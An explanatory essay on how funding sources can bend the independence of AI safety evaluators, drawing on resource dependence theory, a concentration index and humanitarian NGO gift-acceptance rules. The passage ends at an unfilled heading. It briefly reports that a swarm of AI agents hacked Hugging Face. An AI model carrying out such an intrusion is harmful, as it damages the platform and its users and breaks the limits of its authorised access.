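# Funding independence and mission integrity for AI safety organizations: lessons from humanitarian NGOs

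## What is funding independence, and how can money bend a mission?

Funding independence is an organization's ability to lose any one funder without having to change what it says or does. It matters most when an organization works for people who do not pay for the work, because its funders may want something different. Mission integrity means continuing to act on the stated purpose even when that means losing money, access or favour. An organization is captured when it instead serves the interests of a funder or of the body it ought to scrutinize, whether or not anyone intended this.

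Humanitarian organizations have faced this problem for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) safety organizations encountered it more recently, and many get money, computing power or permission to test from the industry they study.

### Two kinds of organization that have to be believed

A humanitarian non-governmental organization (NGO) is a private body that brings food, medical care or shelter to people in wars and disasters. These organizations, and the UN agencies that work beside them, say they follow four principles. The International Organization for Migration (IOM), a UN agency, defines humanity as acting only to help people in crisis, impartiality as giving aid according to need and without discrimination, neutrality as favouring no side in a conflict, and independence as freedom from any political, military, economic or other interest. The Food Security Cluster, which coordinates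 food aid in emergencies, defines independence as the autonomy of humanitarian *objectives*. Under the Cluster's definition, an agency can accept a government grant as long as the government does not set the agency's aims, but accepting one is harder to justify under a strict reading of IOM's.

The humanitarian principles grew out of the Red Cross movement's own. Humanity and impartiality have been part of the law of war since 1949, according to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Humanitarian principles*. OCHA's *Humanitarian Principles* (2023), a briefing from the UN's humanitarian coordination office, traces humanity, impartiality and neutrality to a 1991 General Assembly resolution and dates the addition of independence to 2004. The code of conduct for the Red Cross movement and NGOs in disaster relief applies independence to fundraising. Its signatories promise to "seek to avoid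 dependence upon a single funding source", according to the text reproduced in IFRC's *Briefing on the Code of Conduct* (2016).

Frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop the most capable models. Safety research groups study how these models could cause harm and how to prevent it. Third-party evaluators are outside organizations that test a company's models or review its safety practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among the private evaluators, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute among the government ones. Demand for their work is growing. Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028 (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026).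 In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Until then, most outside evaluators had not seen developers' live internal systems (Charnock, Williams et al., *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

If an army believes that an aid agency works for its enemy, the agency cannot reach people in the territory that army controls. Similarly, nobody can act on an evaluator's report when its readers suspect that the company bought the verdict.

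### Resource dependence theory

The standard account of how funders gain influence comes from the sociology of organizations. It starts with Richard Emerson, who argued in 1962 that power is a property of a relationship, not of a person. Actor A depends more on actor B the more A wants something B controls, and less the more easily A can get it elsewhere. B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, built this into a theory of how outside constraints shape organizations. Jaquette's university lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, set out Pfeffer and Salancik's three conditions for one organization to depend on another.

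The resource has to be important, which depends on its magnitude and its criticality. Magnitude is the resource's share of all inputs, and criticality is whether the organization could keep functioning without it. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, stresses that a resource can be a very small part of total costs and still be critical. For example, permission to test an unreleased model may not appear in an evaluator's accounts, but the evaluation cannot take place without it.

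The holder must also have discretion over who gets the resource. Every organization needs electricity, Jaquette notes, but the electric company cannot simply refuse to sell it. Discretion separates kinds of AI funding that look alike on paper. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, class a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers, but credits for free use of a company's models as only partly so, since the provider can withdraw them at will. (The grant-maker gets its discretion back, of course, on the day the grant comes up for renewal.)

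Finally, the recipient must have few alternative funders. A professor who can get research money from only one foundation depends heavily on it. If several foundations would pay for the same project, no single one has much influence over the professor.

Dependence is high when all three conditions hold, so an organization can lower it by needing less money, securing terms that the funder cannot revoke, or finding other funders. Dependence can also be mutual. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) gives the example of General Motors and Fisher Body, which supplied its car bodies. General Motors could not easily get bodies in volume elsewhere, and Fisher had no other buyer of that size. Similarly, an evaluator with a strong reputation can offer something valuable to an AI company that wants the public to trust its models, but the company can usually go ahead without an evaluation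 where no law requires one.

The theory also applies inside the dependent organization, where whoever brings in the scarce resource gains a larger say in decisions. If most of an NGO's income comes from one ministry, the staff who deal with that ministry gain influence even in meetings unrelated to fundraising. Pfeffer and Salancik thought the choice of leaders was especially important. As Nienhüser explains, outside parties who control resources can influence who gets the top posts, and people tend to prefer candidates with backgrounds like their own. An organization may therefore come to share a funder's outlook without receiving any instructions.

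Nienhüser judges the theory well confirmed, but adds that it does not predict when an organization will comply and when it will resist. Davis and Cobb are more reserved. Much of the early evidence concerned mergers and shared board members among American companies, measured across whole industries, and patterns across industries may not hold for individual firms. One early finding linked industry concentration to the sharing of directors between competitors, which US law has banned since 1914. These apparent competitors were mostly companies in different businesses, such as drug makers and paint makers, that had been grouped into the same broad industry category. The theory is therefore best read as a guide to where pressure will build up, and whether grant-funded organizations give way to that pressure is a separate empirical question.

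### Five channels of influence

A funder can shift a whole field by choosing grantees that fit its views about which problems matter. Those groups hire, publish and train the next cohort, while the others shrink or close. After some years the field leans toward the funder's views, although no single group has changed its mind. The effect is harsher when the party under examination picks its own examiner. Kalkar and colleagues recall that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that did not get a top rating from one agency could go to another that would give it. That arrangement selects lenient examiners and pushes the others to become lenient. Lists of funded projects are often public, but there is seldom any record of the projects that failed to find money or that nobody bothered to propose.

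**Earmarking** means that the donor restricts money to a named use, place or project. Suppose an aid agency wants to run clinics in two provinces and a donor will pay only for the northern one. The agency hires staff, rents offices and builds up local contacts in the north. It plans the following year around the staff and offices it has, so the south drops out of its plans. By then the agency may sincerely describe itself as a specialist in the north. Earmarking leaves the best record of all the channels, because the restriction has to be in the grant agreement to have any effect.

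**Threat of withdrawal.** A funder objects to a statement or a programme and lets the organization know that money is at stake. The organization weighs the harm of giving in against the loss of the grant, and the three conditions above largely determine the result. Nienhüser points out that outsiders who have influenced an organization before expect to succeed again, so compliance invites further demands. An explicit threat can leave a letter, an email or a witness. It is likely to show up in the accounts only if it fails and the funder cancels the grant, because payments continue when the organization gives in.

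**Self-censorship.** An organization can also censor itself because it expects a funder to object. A researcher might pass over a study that could embarrass a company in order to protect next year's access to its models, or a manager might soften an adjective. Adan and colleagues draw on Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who depend on industry infrastructure face this kind of pressure even where nobody censors them. Such decisions may leave no evidence, since the researcher can usually give a respectable reason for choosing a different study and may well believe it.

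**Shared staff and ideas.** This last channel may not require any payment. Few people have the skills to evaluate frontier models, and many of them have worked for the companies or know people who do. Kalkar and colleagues cite a September 2026 analysis by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, which found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and company employees and warned of an intellectual "monoculture". People who learned the same theory of what could go wrong will tend to test for the same dangers and overlook the same ones. It is far easier to trace evaluators' careers than to establish which questions someone with a different background would have asked.

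Some of these channels are more visible than others because influence leaves a record when one party has to communicate it to the other, as with an earmark or an open threat. Selection happens inside the funder, self-censorship happens inside the recipient, and shared assumptions need no communication because both sides already hold them. A history of documented cases will therefore overrepresent earmarks and threats, and the absence of any known threat is rather weak evidence of independence.

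Agreement between funder and recipient, whether it comes from selection or shared ideas, does not by itself show capture. People give money to groups they agree with, and they may agree because the groups are right. An evaluator who once worked at an AI company may also catch things that a complete outsider would miss. The better test is whether the organization could publish a conclusion that hurt the funder and stay in business. An organization can fail this test even if it fully agrees with its funder today.

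### Measuring concentration

Part of that test lends itself to arithmetic. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is, works just as well for a list of funders. Write each funder's contribution as a share of total income, square the shares and add them up:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 1 for an organization with a single funder and approaches 0 as the number of small funders grows. Squaring the shares gives large ones disproportionate weight. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration.

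| Funding mix | Calculation | Index | Equivalent number of equal funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 80, 10 and 10 percent | 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.66 | about 1.5 |
| Ten donors with 10 percent each | 10 × 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 |
| The same ten, counting six as one source | 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 | 0.40 | 2.5 |

The bottom row describes an organization with ten nominally independent donors, six of whom hold their wealth in shares of the same company. If the share price collapses, 60 percent of the organization's income is at risk at once. If the organization publishes something that damages the company, those six donors all lose money, even if they disagree about everything else.

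Counting the six donors as a single source is the extreme case, in which their giving moves together perfectly. If their giving moves together only partly, with a correlation of r between each pair, the index becomes 0.10 + 0.30r. The 0.30 comes from the thirty ordered pairs among the six donors, each of which contributes 0.1 × 0.1. When r is 0.5, the index is 0.25, so the ten donors are equivalent to four equal, independent ones.

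The index measures magnitude and, roughly, the lack of alternatives, but not discretion or criticality. Suppose an AI company gives an evaluator free use of its models, worth 2 percent of the evaluator's resources. This adds 0.0004 to the index. But if the evaluator cannot do its work without those models, the company may have more influence over it than a foundation that provides half the budget through a fixed five-year grant.

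### Independence of money, operations, judgement and access

The word "independence" covers several things, and an organization can have some without the others. Financial independence is funding independence as defined at the start. Operational independence is the ability to carry out and repeat the work with means the organization controls. Editorial independence is the organization's control over what it concludes and publishes. Access independence means not needing a particular party's permission to enter, observe or test, whether or not that party pays anything.

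Adan and colleagues make a similar separation for AI evaluation. They require freedom to judge and publish, the capability to run tests, and enough continuity to keep doing so, and they insist that none of these can replace another. Their opening example is a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents by what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Its staff were credited as co-authors of the report, but the institute did not control the testing. Singapore and the United Kingdom led that work, and no document shows Kenya running a model.

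Access is the easiest of the four to forget, because it does not appear in a budget. Soldiers at a checkpoint can stop an aid convoy from an agency they have never funded, and an AI company can similarly deny access to an evaluator that refuses its money. Some organizations depend less on access. In a comment under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the AI safety group Redwood wrote that being shut out of official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat", since the group does not rely on them much. For an evaluator whose whole business is testing unreleased models, losing access could be an existential threat, however varied its donors.

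## Who pays for AI safety research and evaluation today?

AI companies pay for most publicly reported testing of their models. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes what the model can do, what risks it poses and which tests support those judgements. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organizations behind them and those organizations' funders. Of these evaluations, 68 percent were internal, and the remaining 166 or so came from outside organizations.

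There are few outside evaluators, and the same ones appear in the cards of competing developers. Some take money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Most of the funding comes from a small, recurring set of foundations, companies and governments. With so few funders and evaluators, some overlap is unavoidable. If five foundations each backed four of eight evaluators chosen at random, nearly every evaluator would share a funder with another. The study therefore compared the concentration it found with what chance allocation would produce. The actual concentration was significantly higher, so small numbers alone cannot explain it. Funders may be copying one another's grants, or they may be reaching the same view of who does good work, but the comparison cannot show which.

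The map includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, and the missing information could change the result in either direction. Undisclosed company grants would make the evaluators less independent than they look, while many unnamed small donors would make them more independent. Companies also write their own system cards, and *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that outside assessment remains voluntary, so the map omits any test that the company never cited. Finally, the 68 percent is a count, so a quick benchmark run has the same weight as several weeks of probing by an outside team.

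### Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched it in 2011, and their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Coefficient finds and investigates grants, which the couple fund through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient now advises other donors too. Its chief executive reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from these other donors (Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*). Roughly four-fifths therefore came from Good Ventures. These totals include global health and animal welfare as well as AI.

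Coefficient's share of AI safety funding is harder to determine. In October 2025 it acknowledged that it held "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic money and urged other funders to come in. Transformer, whose own primary funder is Coefficient, quotes this statement in *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). A blog post, *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, puts Coefficient's funding at about $336 million since 2017, or 30 to 40 percent of all tracked funding. This is a rough estimate from a weak source. If it is right, Coefficient alone adds between 0.09 and 0.16 to the Herfindahl index, so the field has the equivalent of at most six to eleven equal funders, even if all the others are tiny.

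Individual organizations can depend on Coefficient much more heavily than the field does. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, received a $36 million grant from Coefficient in November 2025. The following July, a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. Berger told Smith that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He added that government institutes do similar work but have had trouble keeping staff.

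Because of the grant, Redwood did not need OpenAI's money to investigate OpenAI. But few organizations could lose $36 million without changing their plans, so Redwood seems to depend on a foundation instead of the companies it studies. That is probably better as long as the foundation has no stake in those companies.

Moskovitz and Tuna held such a stake personally until early 2025, when they moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from a sale. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. The couple were among Anthropic's earliest investors, and Moskovitz served as a nonvoting observer on its board. The New York Times reported in November 2026 that the holding would be worth "billions" (excerpted in Matrice Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*), but the couple have not given a more exact figure. If the nonprofit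 funds AI safety work, its budget for grantees rises and falls with Anthropic's share price, even though the couple's own wealth no longer does.

Good Ventures is also linked to Anthropic through a board member. Its *Governance* page lists three board members: Tuna, Moskovitz and Divesh Makan, a partner at the investment firm ICONIQ Capital. ICONIQ led Anthropic's Series F funding round, and Makan praised the company's "exceptional trajectory" in the announcement. Makan's two roles show that an interest exists, but they don't show that it ever decided a grant. Coefficient Giving's conflict of interest policy requires staff who investigate grants to disclose close relationships, and it defines a conflict as one between an individual's private interests and official duties. Staff disclosures will not solve the separate problem of overlap between the funder's own assets and the companies its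 grantees examine.

### METR's wider set of donors

METR, a nonprofit evaluator that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, has spread its funding more widely. Its first large funding, about $17 million, came in October 2024 through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED (METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*). In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, about four times as much (METR's *Updates*). The commitments may be paid over several years, so the $71 million is not an annual budget.

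METR's named supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. The list doesn't mention Coefficient, but it is open-ended. A small part of METR's income comes from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. METR reports that it has taken no funding from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free model access from them.

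METR names its donors but not the size of each gift, so outsiders cannot calculate how concentrated its funding is. Some of the money also arrives through intermediaries. METR's listed supporters include a pooled fund run by Longview Philanthropy and a grant-maker called the Astralis Foundation, and Transformer expects both to benefit from donations by Anthropic employees. METR cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. That rule is much harder to apply to pooled money, because an employee can give to a fund whose managers then choose METR, without the employee directing the gift there.

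### New wealth from AI company shares

The sums so far are small compared with what may be coming. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. In March, Transformer had valued the same pledge at about a third of that, $37.8 billion, when the company was valued at $380 billion.

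Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a Public Benefit Fund with 5 percent of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval. For every 50 percent that the company's value rises above a set baseline, the board may add another 2 percent of the shares, which would make the fund grow faster than the company. For example, if the company's value rose 50 percent above the baseline and the board added the 2 percent, the fund would hold 7 percent of the shares, and its value would more than double, from 5 percent of the baseline value to 10.5 percent.

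Anthropic set up the fund as a wholly owned company, not a separate charity, and has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving. It named AI's effect on jobs as one possible use, while its own safety research stays inside the main business. An evaluator that refuses money from AI companies would presumably have to refuse this money too.

OpenAI's counterpart is older and has more formal power. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26 percent of OpenAI and can appoint its board. *Anthropic’s seven cofounders each see net worth more than double* (Shopifreaks, 2026) put OpenAI's valuation in May at $852 billion, which would make the foundation's stake worth about $222 billion. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) gave a lower figure of about $130 billion, which implies a company valuation of $500 billion.

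| Holder | Pledge or stake | Approximate value | Company valuation used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | 80 percent of their equity | $112 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5 percent of the company | $75 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26 percent of the company | $222 billion | $852 billion |

Anthropic's employees are another source of funding. Many early hires used a program in which the company donated three shares' worth for each share they gave, and Olson reports that about half the staff take part in donation matching. According to *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), about 20 percent of Anthropic's shares are meant for the public good, counting the fund and the pledges of founders and employees. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

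The widely circulated figure of $40 billion a year comes from a simple model. In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Spending 10 percent of that each year gives $37 billion, which Berger rounded up in his interview with Smith. Both the listings and the spending rate are assumptions, and a 5 percent rate would halve the result. Americans gave a record $617.2 billion to charity in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), so the new money would add about 6 percent.

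The projection covers giving to every cause, but AI safety is a small field, and 1 percent of $40 billion would be $400 million a year. That is more than the total of $336 million in AI safety giving since 2017 that *Who Funds the Watchdogs* attributes to Coefficient.

Some of the money may arrive late or never. David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly at first, partly because they are busy. He expects Anthropic's people to follow through eventually.

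### Does scrutiny rise and fall with AI valuations?

In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI "is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A derivative is a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else. Taken literally, the claim is true only if AI shares pay for the scrutiny and grants move with the share price.

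That was mostly not the case in 2026. Redwood got its $36 million a year before Anthropic's listing, from a funder whose wealth came mainly from Facebook. Facebook's parent, Meta, also develops AI models, so this fortune is not entirely separate from the industry. METR also raised its $71 million before the listing. Government evaluators rely on public budgets, which have their own problems but do not follow the stock market from month to month.

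A foundation with large assets can also support its grantees through a bad year if it chooses to. Good Ventures Foundation had assets of $7.94 billion and expenses of $377 million in 2024, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. At that rate, its assets would last about 21 years without new income, though its giving has since accelerated.

The claim is more convincing as a forecast. The founders pledged a percentage of their equity rather than a fixed sum, so a 60 percent fall in the share price would cut the pledge's value by 60 percent. Individual employees have no reserve set aside for grantees and may stop giving. Organizations that hire now because they expect gifts in 2027 are most at risk. A crash could also lead AI companies to cut their internal safety teams, in which case internal and external scrutiny would shrink at the same time.

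### The collapse of FTX

AI safety groups suddenly lost a major funder in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed because of mismanagement and fraud. FTX was run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent supporter of effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good. Its foundation's Future Fund had supported AI safety among other causes. After the collapse, nonprofits did not receive promised grants they had counted on, and recipients had to return some of the money already paid out. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that about $32 million a year in AI safety grants disappeared. The field then relied even more on Coefficient.

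FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reports that the stake sold for $884 million in 2024 and that the proceeds went towards repaying FTX's customers. The same business had supported both safety nonprofits and a company that some of them might need to scrutinize.

The grantees here lost their funding without any dispute over what they published. Even a funder that fully shares an organization's mission and doesn't interfere in its work can put it out of business.

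Jeff Kaufman, a director at SecureBio, thinks donations from Anthropic staff would be safer. He told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts of honestly earned shares, even if the AI industry collapsed. He is probably right about money already received, but an organization that had hired twenty people expecting another gift the next year would still have to lay them off.

### A donor's holding is not an instruction

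However, a donor can own shares in a company without protecting it. On the day of the listing, Moskovitz said that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its competitors should "slow down and stop racing", according to the article that Matrice Jacobine excerpted. A slowdown would presumably lower the value of the shares he had given away. Berger also told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

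Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt frontier development, has accused Coefficient of declining to fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The accusation is hard to test from outside, because a funder with no Anthropic shares might also turn down PauseAI if it thought protests do not work. Elmore also has an obvious interest in the matter. But funders seldom leave a record of why they reject a group, so the lack of proof does not count for much against her complaint.

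Personal ties make it even harder to tell whether funding reflects financial interest or shared beliefs. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, where he led the development of the February 2026 version of its safety policy. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has pointed out that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Transformer also found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. People in such a close community may fund each other's work because they believe in it, not for financial gain.

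Moskovitz's public statements are good evidence that he is not telling grantees to go easy on Anthropic, but weaker evidence about what grantees do on their own initiative when they know where the money comes from. Stronger evidence would be a grantee that published something seriously damaging to Anthropic and then had its grant renewed on the same terms.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

A company can also put pressure on an organization's funding without contributing to it. In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, on several nonprofits that had criticized its plan to restructure, including Encode and the Midas Project. OpenAI issued them as part of its litigation with Elon Musk, one of its co-founders, whom it suspected of being behind some of the criticism. Among other things, it asked who funded the groups. Encode and the Midas Project denied that Musk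 funded them.

It is reasonable to ask who funds a critic, and *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* argues for more disclosure of this kind. But answering a subpoena for that information is hard for a nonprofit with a handful of staff, which has to find a lawyer first. The information also goes to the company that the nonprofit criticizes, and a donor who does business with that company, or hopes to, might decide to support something less controversial. Publishing a list of funders in advance would remove some of the reason for a subpoena, but it would not protect donors who fear being on the list.

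## Which money do humanitarian organizations refuse, and how do their rules work?

Many humanitarian and human rights organizations publish rules about whose money they will take. Some ban a source, such as tobacco companies or governments. Others cap the share that may come from certain kinds of donor, or refuse money from a government only while that government is fighting in a particular war. Organizations also refuse gifts over the conditions attached, and many leave hard cases to a committee. Most large organizations combine several of these rules.

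### MSF's private donors

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) provides medical care in wars, epidemics and disasters. Its income was €2.605 billion in 2025, and 98.3 percent of it came from private sources, according to MSF's *International Financial Report 2025* (2026). About 7.45 million individuals gave that year. They supplied 85.7 percent of all income, and their gifts averaged about €227 each, excluding legacies.

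MSF's private income also includes €184 million from trusts and foundations (7 percent of its total income) and €78 million from companies (3 percent). Public institutions gave €25 million, just under 1 percent. The largest public donor, the Swiss development agency, supplied half a percent, so MSF could lose any one government funder with little effect on its budget.

Individuals also attach fewer conditions to their gifts. In the 2025 accounts, donors restricted the use of about 5 percent of the money from individuals, 50 percent of that from private institutions and 96 percent of the grants from public institutions. An aid organization that moves from small donors to institutions will therefore probably face more restrictions on how it spends its money, even if its new funders never object to what it says.

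This kind of income is expensive to raise. MSF spent €398 million on fundraising in 2025, or about 15 cents for every euro it received. It also keeps reserves equal to 7.7 months of spending, which give it time to adjust if donations fall.

### Why MSF excludes certain industries

MSF Ireland's *Corporate Gift Acceptance Policy* (2023) gives a reason for each industry it excludes. Tobacco and alcohol damage health, so a medical organization should not be associated with companies that sell them. Arms manufacturers provide the means to cause suffering, and a link with them could make MSF look less independent.

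The case against taking money from mining and oil companies rests on the economics of extraction, whatever a particular company intends. A mine has to be where the minerals are, and it may operate for twenty years or more. If war breaks out, a bank will leave long before an oil company does, because the oil company would lose its investment and a competitor would take over the site. Extraction companies therefore have a reason to cooperate with whoever controls the territory, including repressive governments. Their projects can also drive people from their homes, and MSF may end up treating those people. Anyone who believes that such a company backs MSF may attack MSF's staff, even if the company has behaved well.

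The pharmaceutical ban is the closest parallel to AI evaluation, because MSF campaigns against some of the industry's practices. MSF wants poorer countries to be able to use compulsory licensing, in which a government lets another manufacturer make a patented drug without the owner's consent. It also supports parallel imports, in which a country buys a patented drug from a place where it costs less. MSF Ireland points out that the industry's international federation objects to both. A drug company that gave to MSF could advertise the gift and weaken the campaign. The ban covers only the companies' money, and MSF still negotiates with them about prices and supply.

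MSF (2018) applies similar reasoning to free medical products, which it refuses except in exceptional circumstances. It argues that the supply of donated drugs may stop, and that a donation programme can reduce the pressure on a manufacturer to lower its prices for everyone. MSF accepts some other in-kind donations, such as consultancy and air miles. Its offices valued all their in-kind donations at €10.8 million in 2025, but the combined accounts exclude these from income, so the 98.3 percent figure does not cover them.

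### Where an industry ban stops

An outright ban on money from an industry settles most cases before a donor offers anything. The people who write the rule make the decision, and fundraisers only apply it. This makes the rule hard to bend for an unusually large gift, but a lot depends on how the rule defines the industry.

MSF-USA's *Corporate gift acceptance policy* (2016) excludes companies that get "a significant portion" of their income from the listed industries, along with their foundations and the groups that lobby for them. MSF EA's *Gift Acceptance Policy For Donations from Corporations* (2022), which covers MSF's Eastern Africa office, sets the threshold at 10 percent of annual revenue. A conglomerate with €100 billion in revenue could therefore sell €9 billion of arms and still pass, while a small workshop that earned €200,000 of its €1 million from gun parts would fail.

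The lists also differ from one MSF office to another. Läkare Utan Gränser, the Swedish office, accepts money from oil and gas companies that operate only in Sweden, and from pharmacies and drug distributors. The Eastern Africa office refuses money from makers of both generic and patented drugs. It considers alcohol companies case by case, while the Irish, American and Swedish offices refuse them. MSF Luxembourg's *Philanthropie* adds betting and adult entertainment to the list. MSF's national offices fund shared operations, so a brewer that the Irish office turned away could in principle fund the same clinics through the Eastern Africa office.

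A list of excluded industries can also miss donors that invest in those industries. An asset manager, for example, may hold shares in many weapons and oil companies. Devex's *BlackRock donation triggers calls for funding reform at MSF* describes staff protests after MSF accepted money from the asset manager BlackRock. MSF's Eastern Africa office now reviews gifts from asset managers individually because of their shareholdings.

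Amnesty International's *Global Fundraising Guidelines* (2018) suggest testing such indirect links by whether the donor owns more than 3 percent of the problematic company or has any management control there. The ownership test would work badly for AI wealth, because a donor's incentive to protect a company depends on how much of the donor's wealth is in it, rather than on how much of the company the donor owns. At Anthropic's listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, a donor whose entire wealth was $40 billion of Anthropic shares would still own less than 3 percent of the company.

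Organizations also disagree about money that comes through a company's employees. Many employers match their staff's donations. MSF-USA refuses matching gifts from excluded industries for the sake of consistency (*Why don't you accept matching gifts from certain companies?*). Amnesty accepts them because it sees matching as an employee benefit triggered by the employee's own decision. It also considers pooled employee giving a minimal risk. METR's ban on gifts from employees of frontier AI companies is stricter than either policy.

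### Government money for human rights work

Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch investigate and publicize abuses. Governments commit or permit many of these abuses, so a government that funded the research could also be a subject of it.

Human Rights Watch's *Financials* rules out direct and indirect donations from governments, government foundations and government officials. A donation counts as indirect if it is made, or appears to be made, on a government's behalf through a relative, a foundation or another intermediary. Because the appearance is enough, the organization doesn't have to prove what an intermediary intended.

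It is still hard to say how far back to trace the money. NGO Monitor, a persistent critic of Human Rights Watch, objects in its profile *Human Rights Watch (HRW)* to the organization's support from Oxfam Novib, the Dutch member of the Oxfam group of aid charities. NGO Monitor says that Oxfam Novib gets the vast majority of its budget from the Dutch government. If Oxfam Novib chose the grant itself rather than on the government's behalf, the money arguably falls outside the ban, but a large cut in Dutch aid could still reduce Human Rights Watch's funding.

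Amnesty International's *Global Fundraising Policy* (2016) allows government money only for human rights education. Offices vary in how much they use this exception. Amnesty International Nepal's *Funding* states that the office takes government money for education but none for research. The British charitable trust has received no government funding since 2020, according to Amnesty International UK Section Charitable Trust's *Trustees Report for the year ended 31 December 2024* (2024).

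The exception for education could cover a good deal of campaigning, because Amnesty's guidelines include "information efforts" that help to build a culture of human rights. To limit the exception, Amnesty's international staff check both the donor and the project, and the office that applies must show that the grant will not pay for other activities.

No accounting rule can stop one grant from freeing up other money. If a government pays €1 million for teaching that Amnesty would have funded anyway, Amnesty has €1 million more to spend on research. The government has no say over that research, but Amnesty would have to cut something if the grant ended.

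Financial need can also push an organization to relax its own ban. In the *Proposal for a motion on the Global Fundraising Policy* (2022), Amnesty International's international board proposed taking money from UN agencies, the European Union and pooled funds for work other than education. Individual governments would still be able to fund only education. A task force on Amnesty's finances had estimated that the change could bring in €14 million between 2022 and 2025, or about €3.5 million a year, roughly 1 percent of Amnesty's income. Treating multilateral funds differently from individual governments is reasonable if no single government controls the fund, but it gives less protection when one government supplies much of the fund's money.

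### Ceilings on dependence

In its guidelines, Amnesty also tells its national offices not to depend too heavily on any one company, foundation or government for restricted income. An office is too dependent on a donor if it could not continue its core human rights work after that donor left. This standard is weaker than funding independence, because an office could meet it and still have to change that work if the donor left.

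In addition to this test, Amnesty requires that companies, foundations and governments together supply no more than half of an office's annual income. To spend €1 million from foundations, an office must therefore raise at least €1 million from other sources, mainly individuals. Amnesty's regional directors can grant exceptions, because in some countries few people give to charity in this way.

A ceiling guards against an organization gradually becoming dependent through grants that each look sensible. Under Amnesty's ceiling, an office could still get 49 percent of its income from one foundation, which is why Amnesty also needs the over-dependency test. Neither rule covers individuals, so a billionaire could personally give 80 percent of an office's income without breaching either. Only the broader 2016 policy, which warns against relying "unsustainably" on any individual source, would apply.

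Even an organization with a very wide base of donors can lose income when many of them give less at the same time. Amnesty International's *Finances and pay* reports that more than 1.7 million people gave in 2023, but the average individual donation was 13 percent lower than the year before as living costs rose. Total income fell 4 percent to €370 million. A ceiling on single donors could not have prevented this, because no single donor could have caused it.

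### Bans that depend on a war or a policy

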